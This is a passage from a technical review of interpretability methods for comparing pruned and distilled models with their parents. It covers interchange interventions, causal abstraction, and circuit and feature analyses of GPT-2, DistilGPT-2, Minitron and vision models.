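An interchange intervention uses activation patching to test what information a value carries. The experimenter inserts a value from a run on a "source" input into a run on a "base" input, then compares the output with what a proposed algorithm would produce if only the corresponding intermediate result came from the source. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs for which the two outputs match. If the network and the algorithm agree under all corresponding interventions, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Causal scrubbing is a related test that makes swaps that should leave the answer unchanged.

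To compare two models, the experimenter takes the source value from the other model. Suppose a dense parent adds three digits a, b and c by storing a + b and then adding c. Copy 1 stores 2(a + b), then halves it and adds c. Copy 2 stores b + c and then adds a. All three models always give the right sum.

1. Run the parent on the base input (1, 2, 3). It stores 3 and would normally output 6.
2. Run a copy on the source input (4, 5, 6) and record its stored value.
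3. Convert that value to the parent's scale, insert it in place of the 3 and let the parent finish. If the copy stores the same intermediate result, the output should be (4 + 5) + 3 = 12.

Copy 1 supplies 18, which the experimenter halves to 9, and the parent outputs 12. Copy 2 supplies 11, and the parent outputs 14. With random digits, inserting Copy 2's value gives the right output only if a and c are equal in the source, so the IIA is 10%. No conversion of the stored value could raise this to 100%, because the sources (4, 5, 6) and (0, 5, 6) both produce 11, but the parent would need 9 for the first and 5 for the second.

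In a real network, an intermediate result is usually spread over many neurons. Grant therefore learns a rotation for each model, which places the shared information in the same coordinates:

h′ = Q_A⁻¹[(I − D)Q_A h_A + D Q_B h_B]

Here h_A is model A's activation on the base input and h_B is model B's on the source input. Q_A and Q_B rotate and rescale the activations, D selects the coordinates to swap, and I − D selects the rest. Q_A⁻¹ then returns the result to model A's coordinates.

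Two models can share an algorithm but respond differently to an intervention if only one has backup components. For example, a pruned copy of GPT-2 small without the backup name movers might choose the name through the same steps as the original but fail when an experimenter ablates the regular name movers. The copy would have kept the original's normal computation but lost its robustness to ablation.

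Ordinary distillation trains a model to copy another model's outputs but doesn't directly train it to match the other's internal responses. *CAuSE* (2025) uses interchange intervention training, which also trains the model so that swapping its internal values has similar effects to making the corresponding swaps in the other model.

### The map between the models

Halving Copy 1's value was harmless, but a more powerful conversion could make Copy 2 pass too. Before Copy 2 computes b + c, it still holds a and b separately. A conversion that reads both can add them and give the parent the required 9. The two models would then agree only because the conversion had computed the missing sum.

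Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is general. They assume that:

- there are at most countably many inputs, and each produces a different hidden state in every layer;
- some hidden state in every layer can produce any given output;
- the network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm;
- the network solves the task.

Under these conditions, some invertible map makes the network agree perfectly with any algorithm for the task. In effect, the map can recover the input from the hidden state, compute the algorithm's intermediate results and produce a new state that leads to the required output.

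They also trained such maps between Pythia models and a simple algorithm for IOI. An eight-layer nonlinear map achieved nearly perfect IIA at every stage of one model's training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. IIA reached 100% even on models with random weights. With linear maps, IIA followed the model's progress more closely.

Even linear maps can mislead, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They trained a map to support the false rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. In a simplified example, let n represent the subject's number and g its gender, with g equal to +1 for "man" and −1 for "woman". The model chooses "is" if n is positive and "are" if n is negative. Both subjects are singular, so n is +1 for both, and g has no effect on the verb.

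A linear map can describe this state with the coordinates g and n − g. For "man", these are 1 and 0. Inserting the g of "woman" while holding n − g at 0 makes both g and n equal to −1, so the model outputs "are". The reverse swap gives n = 3, so the model outputs "is". Swaps in both directions support the false rule because, under this map, changing g, which the model doesn't use, also changes n, which controls the verb.

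The researchers found such a map in Pythia-1B. They found another for a more plausible hypothesis, that Llama-3.1-8B uses a "carry the one" signal when it adds two-digit numbers. Swapping that signal changed the tens digit as predicted. But ablating the two dimensions behind it lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while ablating two random dimensions left accuracy at about 99.1%. They regard this as strong evidence that the model doesn't need the signal, although later components could be compensating for its loss.

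Researchers disagree about when such a result is an error. Makelov and colleagues (2023) warned of "interpretability illusions" in subspace interventions. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) responds that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if some map, however complex, allows control over the network. But it argues that this explains little unless the map also helps to predict what the network will do on new inputs.

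The nonlinear IOI maps fail that requirement, because IIA was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. But new inputs may not expose the false verb rule, since a map that relies on gender can also work for unfamiliar nouns. When the model can do the task, ablating the dimensions that the map uses is a better check.

Grant's restrictions address a weakness of model stitching, in which researchers train a map to join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, then test whether the combination works. According to *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), stitching can often join even distant layers with high accuracy. It replaces the whole hidden state and can draw on information that the first network ignores. In the counting networks, stitching worked almost perfectly with a two-dimensional map, while Grant's method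 needed four dimensions. Grant's method also swaps values in both directions and within each model, and Grant reports the IIA from the worst direction.

For a pruned copy, the simplest restriction is to match each surviving component to its counterpart in the parent instead of learning a map. This fixed matching can't add a computation of its own, but finetuning may have given the surviving component a different role.

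### Pruning and abstraction as the same operation

Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, uses such a fixed map to treat pruning and causal abstraction as the same operation. Both replace some neurons with constants, or with simple functions of the remaining neurons. If a neuron's average value is 3 and its outgoing weight is 2, the experimenter can delete it and add 6 to the next layer's bias. A developer would judge the smaller network by its accuracy, but Asiaee judges it as an abstraction by swapping the surviving neurons' values between inputs in both networks and checking whether the two networks still predict the same class as each other.

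Accuracy was a poor guide to which neurons mattered. Asiaee removed up to three-quarters of the hidden neurons in the last MLP block of a small vision transformer, then finetuned the model. Accuracy ended within 0.7 percentage points of the original 84.62% for all six methods of choosing the neurons. Random selection gave the highest accuracy, 85.30%.

Interchange tests on another image classifier, without finetuning, showed a clearer difference:

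| Share of neurons kept | IIA with Asiaee's selection | IIA with random selection |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.858 | 0.723 |
| 50% | 0.675 | 0.538 |
| 25% | 0.483 | 0.378 |

These results show that recovering accuracy is weak evidence that pruning kept the right components. Asiaee did not run the interchange test on the finetuned transformer, so the results don't show whether it lost its mechanism.

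Asiaee scores a neuron by multiplying the variance of its activation by its squared outgoing weights. Rescaling neurons, as in the CKA example, doesn't affect this score. When Asiaee rescaled a network without changing its function, the score selected the same neurons as before. The sets selected by variance alone before and after rescaling had an overlap of 0.346, about what chance would produce. On the original networks, however, the two methods had almost the same IIA.

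Asiaee also proves a link between the two standards. Let D₂ be the average squared change in the logits under the swaps, and suppose the original network's top class always leads by at least γ. Then:

IIA ≥ 1 − 4D₂/γ²

If γ is 2 and D₂ is 0.1, IIA is at least 90%. The bound isn't very useful when the leads are small, because a slight change can then alter the answer.

### Carrying circuit scores to a larger model

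There is no fixed map between models of different sizes, so Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, learn a map between the importance scores of their components. They multiply the small model's scores by a matrix W to predict the large model's scores, then convert the predicted scores into gates like those of a learned mask. They train W to preserve the large model's predictions with as few open gates as possible.

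The main test went from a 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 model to a 3-billion-parameter one. The table gives CPR scores, as used in the MIB benchmark. Higher scores are better. A random W scored 0.25 on every task.

| Task | Scores computed on the large model | Scores carried over by a W trained on other tasks | Small model's scores scrambled first |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Multiple choice | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
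| Addition | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder questions) | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The small model's scores evidently contain useful information, because scrambling them lowered the result on every task. But on addition and subtraction, their apparent advantage over direct measurement means little, because the direct scores were hardly better than random. Transfer was weaker when the models differed more in size, and in Qwen-2.5 models.

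W's success doesn't establish that the models share a mechanism. W connects 528 components to 700, so it has 369,600 adjustable numbers, and Shao and colleagues train it on the large model's own behaviour. Testing on a new task rules out simple memorisation of that task's circuit. But W could have learned which components of the large model are useful for many tasks, which may be why the scrambled scores did fairly well on ARC-Easy.

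### Controls for a fair comparison

A comparison between a sparse model and its dense parent needs several controls:

- **A dense model with the same finetuning.** Developers often finetune a model after pruning it, and this can change the mechanism on its own. Giving the dense parent the same finetuning, as some researchers do with vision models, isolates the effect of pruning.
- **Matched fidelity.** Each circuit should reproduce its own model equally well before anyone compares their sizes or components. If the parent's circuit recovers 95% of its score with 40 heads and the copy's recovers 80% with 20, the copy's circuit may be smaller only because it met a lower standard.
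- **Random circuits of equal size.** Two random sets of 26 heads from GPT-2 small share 4.7 heads on average, which is about 10% of the heads in either set. Two random halves of a network overlap by about a third. An overlap between real circuits is evidence of a shared mechanism only if it clearly exceeds the level expected by chance.

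## Known circuits in pruned and distilled copies of GPT-2

Researchers know much of how GPT-2 small performs IOI, so they can check an altered copy head by head instead of searching for a new circuit. In October 2026, Faumi and Sumanathilaka published one study on pruned copies and another on DistilGPT-2, a distilled copy with half as many layers. Most of these copies did badly on the tasks, so their circuits can show how a behaviour breaks down, but not whether a model that still answers correctly has changed its method.

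### Twelve ways to prune GPT-2

Faumi and Sumanathilaka made twelve pruned copies by combining three choices: whether to remove attention heads or MLP neurons, whether to pick them by magnitude or at random, and whether to remove 30%, 50% or 70% of them. To prune by magnitude, they zeroed the heads whose query weights were smallest overall, or the neurons whose input weights from the residual stream were smallest. They did not retrain any of the copies.

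Every copy was tested on IOI and on Greater-Than, the task of completing a date range with a year later than the starting year. Perplexity was measured on simple children's stories.

| Removed | IOI accuracy | IOI logit difference | Greater-Than accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 2.942 | 94.0% | 11.5 |
| 30% of heads, by magnitude | 51.4% | 0.200 | 66.1% | 23.4 |
| 30% of heads, at random | 36.4% | −0.706 | 49.9% | 140.1 |
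| 30% of neurons, by magnitude | 17.7% | −2.475 | 0.2% | 74.6 |
| 30% of neurons, at random | 35.6% | −0.896 | 33.8% | 102.1 |
| 50% of heads, by magnitude | 45.7% | −0.199 | 53.5% | 41.2 |
| 50% of heads, at random | 31.0% | −0.593 | 1.0% | 140.7 |
| 50% of neurons, by magnitude | 33.7% | −1.318 | 0.0% | 262.3 |
| 50% of neurons, at random | 38.2% | −0.502 | 0.0% | 300.5 |
| 70% of heads, by magnitude | 47.9% | −0.113 | 17.7% | 83.8 |
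| 70% of heads, at random | 41.6% | −0.242 | 8.2% | 538.4 |
| 70% of neurons, by magnitude | 42.2% | −0.692 | 0.0% | 18,934 |
| 70% of neurons, at random | 47.9% | −0.038 | 0.0% | 1,126 |

Guessing between the two names would give an IOI accuracy of 50%, so no copy could still do the task.

### Missing heads and misdirected heads

The IOI circuit failed when Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed half of the heads by magnitude. The name movers, negative name movers and backup name movers no longer wrote anything towards either name, and the attention of the zeroed heads became uniform. These heads gave 0.067 of their attention to the right name and 0.133 to the subject, as expected when attention is spread equally over 15 tokens and the subject occurs twice. Without them, the model performed close to chance.

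Removing 30% of the neurons by magnitude left all 26 heads of the circuit untouched, but the model now preferred the wrong name on more than four sentences in five. Direct logit attribution, which measures what each head writes straight to the output, shows how the heads' contributions changed:

| Head class | Intact GPT-2 | 30% of neurons removed by magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | +3.58 | −1.10 |
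| Backup name movers | +0.43 | −0.51 |
| Negative name movers | −2.09 | +0.48 |
| S-inhibition heads | +0.38 | +0.08 |

The name movers still copied a name, but they attended to the subject. L9H6 gave 0.650 of its attention to the subject and 0.051 to the correct name, while L9H9 gave 0.600 to the subject and 0.123 to the correct name. The negative name movers lower the score of whatever name they attend to, so attending to the subject too would explain their change of sign.

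Pruning didn't change the heads' weights, so the cause must lie in the residual stream they read. Wang and colleagues had found that GPT-2 fails at IOI when they ablate all its MLP blocks together, and that false signals from the S-inhibition heads make it rank the subject above the other name. Both effects seem to occur in the pruned model. Losing the S-inhibition signal alone might leave the subject with twice as much attention as the other name, because the subject occurs twice. L9H6 gave it nearly 13 times as much, so something in the damaged stream was increasing the head's attention to the subject.

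The four classes of circuit heads in the table add up to about −1.05, less than half of the final logit difference of −2.475. Other components therefore also pushed the output towards the wrong name.

Heavier neuron pruning weakened the preference for the wrong name, with the logit difference rising to −1.318 at 50% and −0.692 at 70%. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute this to a residual stream so degraded that the heads could no longer distinguish the names. They also saw a partial reversal after removing 30% of the heads at random. Magnitude selection mostly removed late heads, including those that write the answer, while random selection also removed early heads that direct the attention of the name movers. They conclude that the circuit reverses when pruning spares the name movers but destroys the information they depend on.

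### Greater-Than in the same models

Greater-Than relies more on MLP blocks. In intact GPT-2, the MLP blocks in layers 8 to 10 contribute the most to the answer, and the strongest attention head, L9H1, contributes about as much as the weakest of these three blocks. Removing neurons almost completely destroyed the behaviour. With 30% removed by magnitude, the model chose a later year only 0.2% of the time, far less often than random guessing would.

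Removing heads by magnitude did less harm, and accuracy was still 53.5% with half of them removed. Patching L9H1's activations had a larger effect in the models with heads removed, which Faumi and Sumanathilaka interpret as compensation for missing output heads. The neurons evidently supply information that the heads need in IOI, while in Greater-Than they do much of the computation themselves.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that the type of component matters more than the share removed. But an MLP block in GPT-2 has twice as many weights as the 12 heads in its layer, so removing 30% of the neurons deletes twice as many weights as removing 30% of the heads.

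### What ordinary tests would have caught

The main argument against judging pruned models by their outputs is that perplexity is a poor guide to which of two damaged models has kept a particular ability. The copy with the reversed circuit had a perplexity of 74.6, better than the 140.1 of the copy that lost 30% of its heads at random, but it did much worse on IOI.

However, this model's perplexity of 74.6 is more than six times the parent's 11.5, which is enough to show that it is damaged. A simple accuracy test on IOI would also have caught the problem. When there are only two answers, an accuracy of 17.7% shows that the model is consistently wrong, contrary to Faumi and Sumanathilaka's argument that accuracy can't distinguish such a model from an uncertain one. Checking only whether the circuit's heads are still there would have missed the damage.

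Their explanation of the reversal also conflicts with their method. They blame the loss of the largest neurons, which they think help the heads locate names, but they describe removing the neurons with the smallest input weights. At least two other explanations fit that description:

- **Uneven damage across layers.** Magnitude selection compared neurons across the whole model and could have removed most of one layer, while random selection took the same share from each. In support, a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to rebuild GPT-2's activations from a small number of features) had a relative error of 0.44 at layer 1 of the intact model, 0.69 after random neuron pruning and 155.87 after magnitude pruning.
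- **Loss of a constant signal.** A neuron with small input weights has nearly the same output on every token, so removing it mainly deletes a constant that later layers may need. Adding each neuron's average output back as a bias, as Asiaee did, would show how much of the damage this causes.

All the random selections used one seed, so the differences between random and magnitude pruning could be partly due to chance. Retraining the pruned models might also repair the circuit or build a new one. The sample size is also unclear. Faumi and Sumanathilaka report 300 sentences, but no whole number out of 300 comes to 94.8%. Their distillation study reports identical figures for GPT-2 on 1,000 prompts, so the correct sample size is probably 1,000.

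### From GPT-2 to DistilGPT-2

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to every possible next token. Developers usually soften these probabilities by dividing the logits z by a temperature T:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2% at a temperature of 1, but 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 2. At the higher temperature, the student can learn more from how the teacher ranks the less likely tokens.

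DistilGPT-2 has six layers and 82 million parameters, while GPT-2 has 12 layers and 124 million. *What Survives Distillation* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compared the two models on IOI and Greater-Than. DistilGPT-2's perplexity on the children's stories was about 50% higher than GPT-2's (17.6 against 11.5).

On IOI, the student was right only 35.2% of the time, with a logit difference of −0.467. No student layer contributed more than 0.017 towards the right name, compared with 2.74 from layer 9 of GPT-2. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found some student heads with attention patterns similar to those of the name movers, but none favoured the right name over the subject as a name mover does. They suggest, but did not test, that the student may simply tend to predict names it has seen more often. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, had also found that DistilGPT-2 fails at IOI, with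 a logit difference of −0.29 against the teacher's 3.26.

The student did much better on Greater-Than. It gave later years a total probability of 0.750, which is 87.7% of GPT-2's 0.855, and its accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 94.0% for GPT-2. The strongest contributions came from layer 4 in the student and layer 9 in GPT-2. The attention pattern of the student's L4H1 closely matched that of GPT-2's L9H1, with a mean correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that distillation moved the mechanism into the shallower network.

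### Whether the Greater-Than head moved

L4H1 may instead have started as a copy of L9H1. Faumi and Sumanathilaka note that the student began with every other layer of the teacher. According to a model card published by Microsoft, DistilGPT-2 was trained with a procedure similar to the one used for DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT. Li, El Mesbahi and colleagues (2021) report in *A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models* that DistilBERT began with its teacher's layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11. If DistilGPT-2 began with the same layers of GPT-2, its layer 4 was originally GPT-2's layer 9.

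Haskins and Adams studied IOI and a task in which the model continues a sequence of numbers scattered through text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." They matched heads by their roles, and these matches provide further evidence. The last column below shows where each GPT-2 head would be if DistilGPT-2 had copied the same layers as DistilBERT.

| Role | GPT-2 head | Match in DistilGPT-2 | Expected position of a copy |
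|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting numbers | L4H4 | L2H4 | L2H4 |
| Moving numbers to the last token | L7H11 | L3H11 | L3H11 |
| Finding the next number | L9H1 | L4H1 | L4H1 |
| Previous-token (IOI) | L4H11 | L2H11 | L2H11 |
| Duplicate-token (IOI) | L0H1 | L0H5 | L0H1 |
| Name mover (IOI) | L9H9 | L5H2 | L4H9 |
| Induction (IOI) | L5H5 | L3H10 | none |

Four of the seven matching heads are in the exact positions they would have if they had been copied from the teacher. Heads have no natural order within a layer, so this would be very unlikely if the student had developed them independently. The other three match less closely, with noisier or weaker attention patterns.

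Copying may also explain what the student lacks, because it probably never received GPT-2's layers 1 and 8. Haskins and Adams found no counterpart in the student to L1H5, which attends to earlier numbers, or to the MLP block in layer 8, which pushes GPT-2 towards repeating the last number. They suggest instead that distillation discarded functions that were unimportant or unhelpful.

This affects the IOI comparison too. Faumi and Sumanathilaka treated all circuit heads from GPT-2's layers 6 to 11 as absent, because the student has only layers 0 to 5. For the causal tests, they matched the remaining heads by layer and head number. But the student's L5H5, which they tested as an induction head, probably began as a copy of GPT-2's L11H5. If the likely layer map is correct, the student had copies of 13 of the circuit's 26 heads, including two name movers and two S-inhibition heads but none of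 the four induction heads. The weak effects of the heads they tested are therefore weak evidence about what became of the original circuit. Their comparison of internal representations has the same problem. CKA similarity was 0.314 between layer 5 of the student and layer 5 of GPT-2, but averaged 0.790 between late layers at similar relative depths.

A copied head can still change during training. Haskins and Adams measured how often the correct next number was among the five tokens a head promoted most. This happened on 87% of prompts for the teacher's L9H1 and 97% for the student's L4H1. The last number already in the sequence was among the top five on 59% of prompts for L9H1 and 4% for L4H1. The student's head had become much more specialised despite its similar attention pattern, so a close match in attention patterns doesn't establish that two heads do the same thing.

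Faumi and Sumanathilaka acknowledge that they haven't verified the whole Greater-Than circuit. They didn't trace the route from the heads that encode the year to the final answer. L4H1 and L9H1 are probably related, but it isn't clear how much of the surrounding mechanism survived.

### Whether depth decides which circuits survive

Faumi and Sumanathilaka propose that a circuit survives if its essential computations fit into the student's remaining layers. They call this compressibility and say this explanation needs testing on more circuits and models. With only two circuits in one student, other differences between the tasks could also explain the results, such as how much each task relies on MLP blocks and which of its heads were in the copied layers.

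Results from Haskins and Adams also count against a simple version of the idea. DistilBERT has six layers too, but it performs IOI with a logit difference of 3.69, compared with 5.27 for its teacher. BERT models can use later words as well as earlier ones, so they may solve the task differently, but six layers are evidently enough for some transformers to perform it.

DistilGPT-2's results on number sequences are hard to explain by depth alone. With digits, its logit difference was 3.75, compared with 6.11 for the teacher. With number words, such as "four, five, six", its logit difference fell to −1.64, and the teacher's fell to 3.81. Both versions require the model to find the last number and work out the next, so they should need a similar number of steps.

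### Greater reliance on single components

Haskins and Adams argue that distilled models depend more heavily on fewer components. For the digit task, they kept every head or MLP block whose ablation lowered the logit difference by at least 20%. The circuits preserved 81% of GPT-2's score and 80% of DistilGPT-2's, so they can be compared at nearly equal fidelity. Ablating either circuit brought its model's logit difference slightly below zero.

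Individual heads mattered more in the student:

| Ablated head's role | GPT-2: share of score lost | Logit difference lost | DistilGPT-2: share of score lost | Logit difference lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting numbers | 33% | 2.0 | 88% | 3.3 |
| Moving numbers | 42% | 2.5 | 73% | 2.7 |
| Finding the next number | 35% | 2.1 | 78% | 2.9 |

The percentages make the difference look larger than it is because the student starts from a lower score. For the head that moves numbers, the absolute losses are almost equal. The other two heads became more important, possibly because the student has fewer components that can compensate.

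They also propose a score for how well a student's internal computation matches its teacher's:

A = average of S × (1 − |I_teacher − I_student|)

S is the similarity between each teacher component and the closest student component. Each I is the effect of ablating a component, scaled so that the most important component in its model has a value of 1.

DistilGPT-2 scores 0.918 on IOI even though it can't do the task. Most components have little effect in either model, and each such pair raises the average. Suppose a teacher has 100 components, five of them essential, and each has a similarity of 0.95 to its match in the student. If the five essential ones have no effect in the student and the other 95 have no effect in either model, the score is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. A student could therefore lose an entire circuit and still get a high score. Even GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not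 teacher and student, score 0.765 on the number task.

### Features in distilled reasoning models

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, studied features instead of circuits. They compared Qwen models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained on text written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with the Qwen models they started from. For each pair, they used a crosscoder, which learns a single set of features that can reconstruct the activations of both models. A feature is specific to one model if its vector is large in that model and close to zero in the other.

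The distilled and original models shared most features, but the distilled models also had features for checking a calculation or reconsidering an answer. When Baek and Tegmark ablated features linked to words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", the scores of those words fell sharply in the distilled models but hardly changed in the original ones. Strengthening one feature made a distilled model produce very long reasoning about "What is 5-1?".

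These experiments suggest that distillation changed the Qwen models and that the new features affect their behaviour. Part of the difference under ablation, though, comes from how Baek and Tegmark selected the features. They chose ones with larger vectors in the distilled model, so ablating them removes more from that model. They also didn't examine DeepSeek-R1's internals, so their results can't show whether the distilled models acquired its mechanisms or developed their own.

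### A student that still performs the task

The most informative case is a copy that performs as well as the original model through a different mechanism. Haskins and Adams cite 2024 work by Cindy Wu and colleagues, who found that distilled models often rely on misleading correlations instead of the teacher's reasoning. Wu and colleagues tested how the models responded to altered inputs but didn't examine their internal computations.

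Haskins and Adams compare Llama-3.1-8B with a student model called Minitron. Minitron's developers removed 16 of Llama's 32 layers, then trained the smaller model on 94 billion tokens to match the original's predictions. On number sequences, the student had a logit difference of 4.87, slightly higher than the teacher's 4.18.

The student was more sensitive to ablation than the teacher. Eight of the student's heads and MLP blocks each caused a drop of at least 20% when ablated, compared with two of the teacher's. The first two MLP blocks were essential in both models, and the student's other six critical components were all in its last three layers. Ablating a component had an average effect of 2.20% in the student and 0.84% in the teacher.

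Some of that gap in the averages comes from the student's smaller size. With 32 heads and one MLP block per layer, the teacher has 1,056 components and the student has 528, so the same total effect would give the student twice the average. Haskins and Adams also report that 2.27% of the student's components and 0.95% of the teacher's caused drops of more than 10%, which is 12 and 10 components respectively. So the two models have a similar number of moderately important components, and the clearer difference is that several of the student's have much larger effects.

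These results show that two models can perform equally well but respond differently to damage. The student may still reach its answers by the same steps as Llama, with fewer backups. Haskins and Adams did not extract full circuits from these models because the models are so large. Since Minitron's layers began as copies of Llama's, interchange interventions between matched components could test whether the two models follow the same steps.

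## Features and circuits in pruned models without a known mechanism

For most behaviours of most models, nobody has a hand-checked circuit that would let researchers compare a pruned copy with its parent head by head. They compare what individual units respond to, how large a circuit a search finds in each model, or which features an autoencoder learns from the activations. Some of these measures can look normal even when the pruned model no longer works.

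### Interpretable units in ResNet-50

Frankle and Bau (*Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, 2019) studied ResNet-50, a convolutional network that classifies photographs, using network dissection, a method that looks for units that detect a concept people can name. The network processes images in which people have labelled colours, textures, objects and scenes pixel by pixel. The method marks the regions where a unit is most active and compares them with the regions labelled as a given concept. It divides the area where the two overlap by the total area they cover, and a unit counts as interpretable if this ratio exceeds 0.05.

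Frankle and Bau removed 20% of a network's remaining weights at a time. After each round, they reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and retrained the network. With 16.8% of its weights left, the network was as accurate as the original and had as many interpretable units. Below that level, accuracy and the number of interpretable units declined together. With 11% left, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those (roughly 56% of the original interpretable units) detected the same concept as before.

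That share is high for a network that had to relearn so much, but it is hard to interpret without a control. A dense network retrained from the same early weights would show how much of the change came from retraining alone. Another limitation is that network dissection measures only what a unit responds to. A unit could still detect dogs after later layers had stopped using its output, and only an intervention would reveal this.

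### Class circuits in a pruned vision transformer

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, used both a finetuned control and interventions. The main model was DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies an image by processing it as a sequence of patches. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of its weights with one of two methods. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda also considers how strong each weight's input usually is:

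score = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

W_ij is the weight from input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖ is the size of that input over a sample of data. Suppose one weight is 0.5 and its input has size 0.1, while another is 0.1 and its input has size 2. Magnitude pruning removes the second weight. Wanda gives them scores of 0.05 and 0.2, so it removes the first, which contributes less to the output. Wanda compares each weight only with others that feed the same output, so every output loses the same share of its inputs.

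The pruned copies then recovered accuracy through finetuning, either on the correct labels or by distillation from the dense parent. As a control, Zhang gave the unpruned parent the same label finetuning, and its accuracy fell from 83.7% to 81.6%. The label-finetuned Wanda copies reached 80.4% with 70% of weights removed and 61.5% with 90% removed.

#### More modular weights

Pruning made the weights more modular. Zhang divided the units of each MLP block into 12 groups with strong connections inside each group, then measured how much of the connection strength crossed between groups. The modularity gap is this measure in shuffled copies of the block minus its value in the real block. The gap was 0.27 in the dense model and in the finetuned control, 0.54 after Wanda removed 70% of the weights, and 1.03 after it removed 90%. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights and left the zeros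 in place, the gap at 70% was 0.33, so most of the added structure lies in the positions of the zeros.

#### Comparable circuits

To test whether decisions also became simpler, Zhang searched for class circuits. A class circuit is a set of nodes that, with every other node set to its mean value, still reproduces whether the full model chooses a particular class. The nodes include MLP neurons, the queries, keys and values of whole heads, and single dimensions of other activations. DeiT-III has 74,160 of them.

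The search used learned masks, as Gao and colleagues had for weight-sparse language models, but with changes to avoid the faults Drori found in that method. One change was to train each circuit to match the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels. When Zhang trained masks on labels, they could learn to assign images of an unrelated class to the target class, with 92.9% accuracy on new images, using 19.0% of the dense model's nodes. Drori's pruning had similarly produced circuits for a nonsense task.

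Another change was a limit on how far normalisation can amplify the nodes that remain. Every LayerNorm divides by

max(s_clean, s)

where s_clean is the scale in the full model on the same image and s is the scale after ablation. If s_clean is 5 and ablation reduces the scale to 2, the clamp still divides by 5, which keeps the remaining signal at its original strength. Drori had frozen the scale at its original value, but this can fail in the other direction. If the inserted means push the scale up to 50, dividing by 5 leaves values ten times too large. In Zhang's tests, exact freezing made training unstable, and nine circuits ended with no nodes at all.

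Zhang also compared circuits at matched fidelity, measured with Cohen's κ:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a model predicts a class on 10% of images, a circuit that never predicts it agrees with the model 90% of the time. Chance agreement is also 90%, so κ is 0. Correcting for chance matters most for the 90%-sparse models, which often fail to predict the class. For each class, Zhang set the target faithfulness to that of the least faithful circuit from any model, then trimmed the other models' circuits to the smallest size that still reached it.

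#### Circuits of similar size

The table gives average results for 100 classes, with Wanda as the pruning method.

| Model | Circuit size, share of all nodes | Difference from dense, percentage points | Classes with a smaller circuit than dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 15.0% | – | – |
| 70% removed, distilled | 15.6% | +0.57 | 30 |
| 70% removed, trained on labels | 15.8% | +0.75 | 31 |
| 90% removed, distilled | 15.9% | +0.84 | 35 |
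| 90% removed, trained on labels | 15.8% | +0.72 | 32 |

The 95% confidence intervals for all four differences lie above zero. The increases are roughly 420 to 620 nodes on top of about 11,100. Finetuning explains a small part of them. In a separate comparison, circuits were 0.24 points larger in the finetuned control than in the dense model, and another 0.58 points larger in the 70%-sparse model trained on labels. Magnitude pruning enlarged the circuits by 2.12 points.

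Pruning removed weights throughout the model, so counting weights instead of nodes would exaggerate how much the circuits were simplified. The pruned models' circuits contain about 3 times fewer weights than the dense model's at 70% sparsity and 9 times fewer at 90%, but their share of the remaining weights is similar. The dense circuits contain 22.8% of the dense model's weights, while the circuits of the label-trained copies contain 24.2% and 24.9% of the weights that survived. By contrast, models trained from the start with sparse weights had circuits with far fewer edges. Zhang suggests that such training can organise computation around sparsity, whereas pruning deletes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised.

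The evidence for a small increase in nodes is weaker than the evidence against a decrease. Without the clamp, circuits of the distilled models appeared 0.18 points smaller than those of dense models at 70% sparsity and 2.32 points smaller at 90%, but neither difference was statistically clear. When ablated nodes took values from other images instead of their means, the 70%-sparse model still had larger circuits, but the 90%-sparse model showed no clear difference. Showing all training images of one class first made the distilled 90%-sparse model's circuits 6.1 points larger than those of the dense model, compared with 1.46 points when the images were shuffled.

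Trimming also leaves circuits much larger than their minimum size. In the dense model, a search with a stronger size penalty reached the same fidelity with about 7 points fewer nodes. The reduction was similar in the pruned models, so the excess affects the absolute sizes much more than the comparison between dense and pruned models.

Circuits in sparse models may need more nodes partly because these models tolerate less ablation. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of nodes with their means, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-sparse models kept 50–55%, and the 90%-sparse models kept 1–2%. But the 70%-sparse models made by magnitude pruning and by Wanda tolerated ablation equally well, and their circuits still differed in size.

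None of this shows whether a pruned model uses the same nodes as its parent. Two searches on the same model found circuits that shared only 65% of the nodes appearing in either one, so Zhang compared circuit sizes rather than individual nodes. A pruned model could have circuits of nearly the same size that compute something different.

#### What the finetuned control revealed

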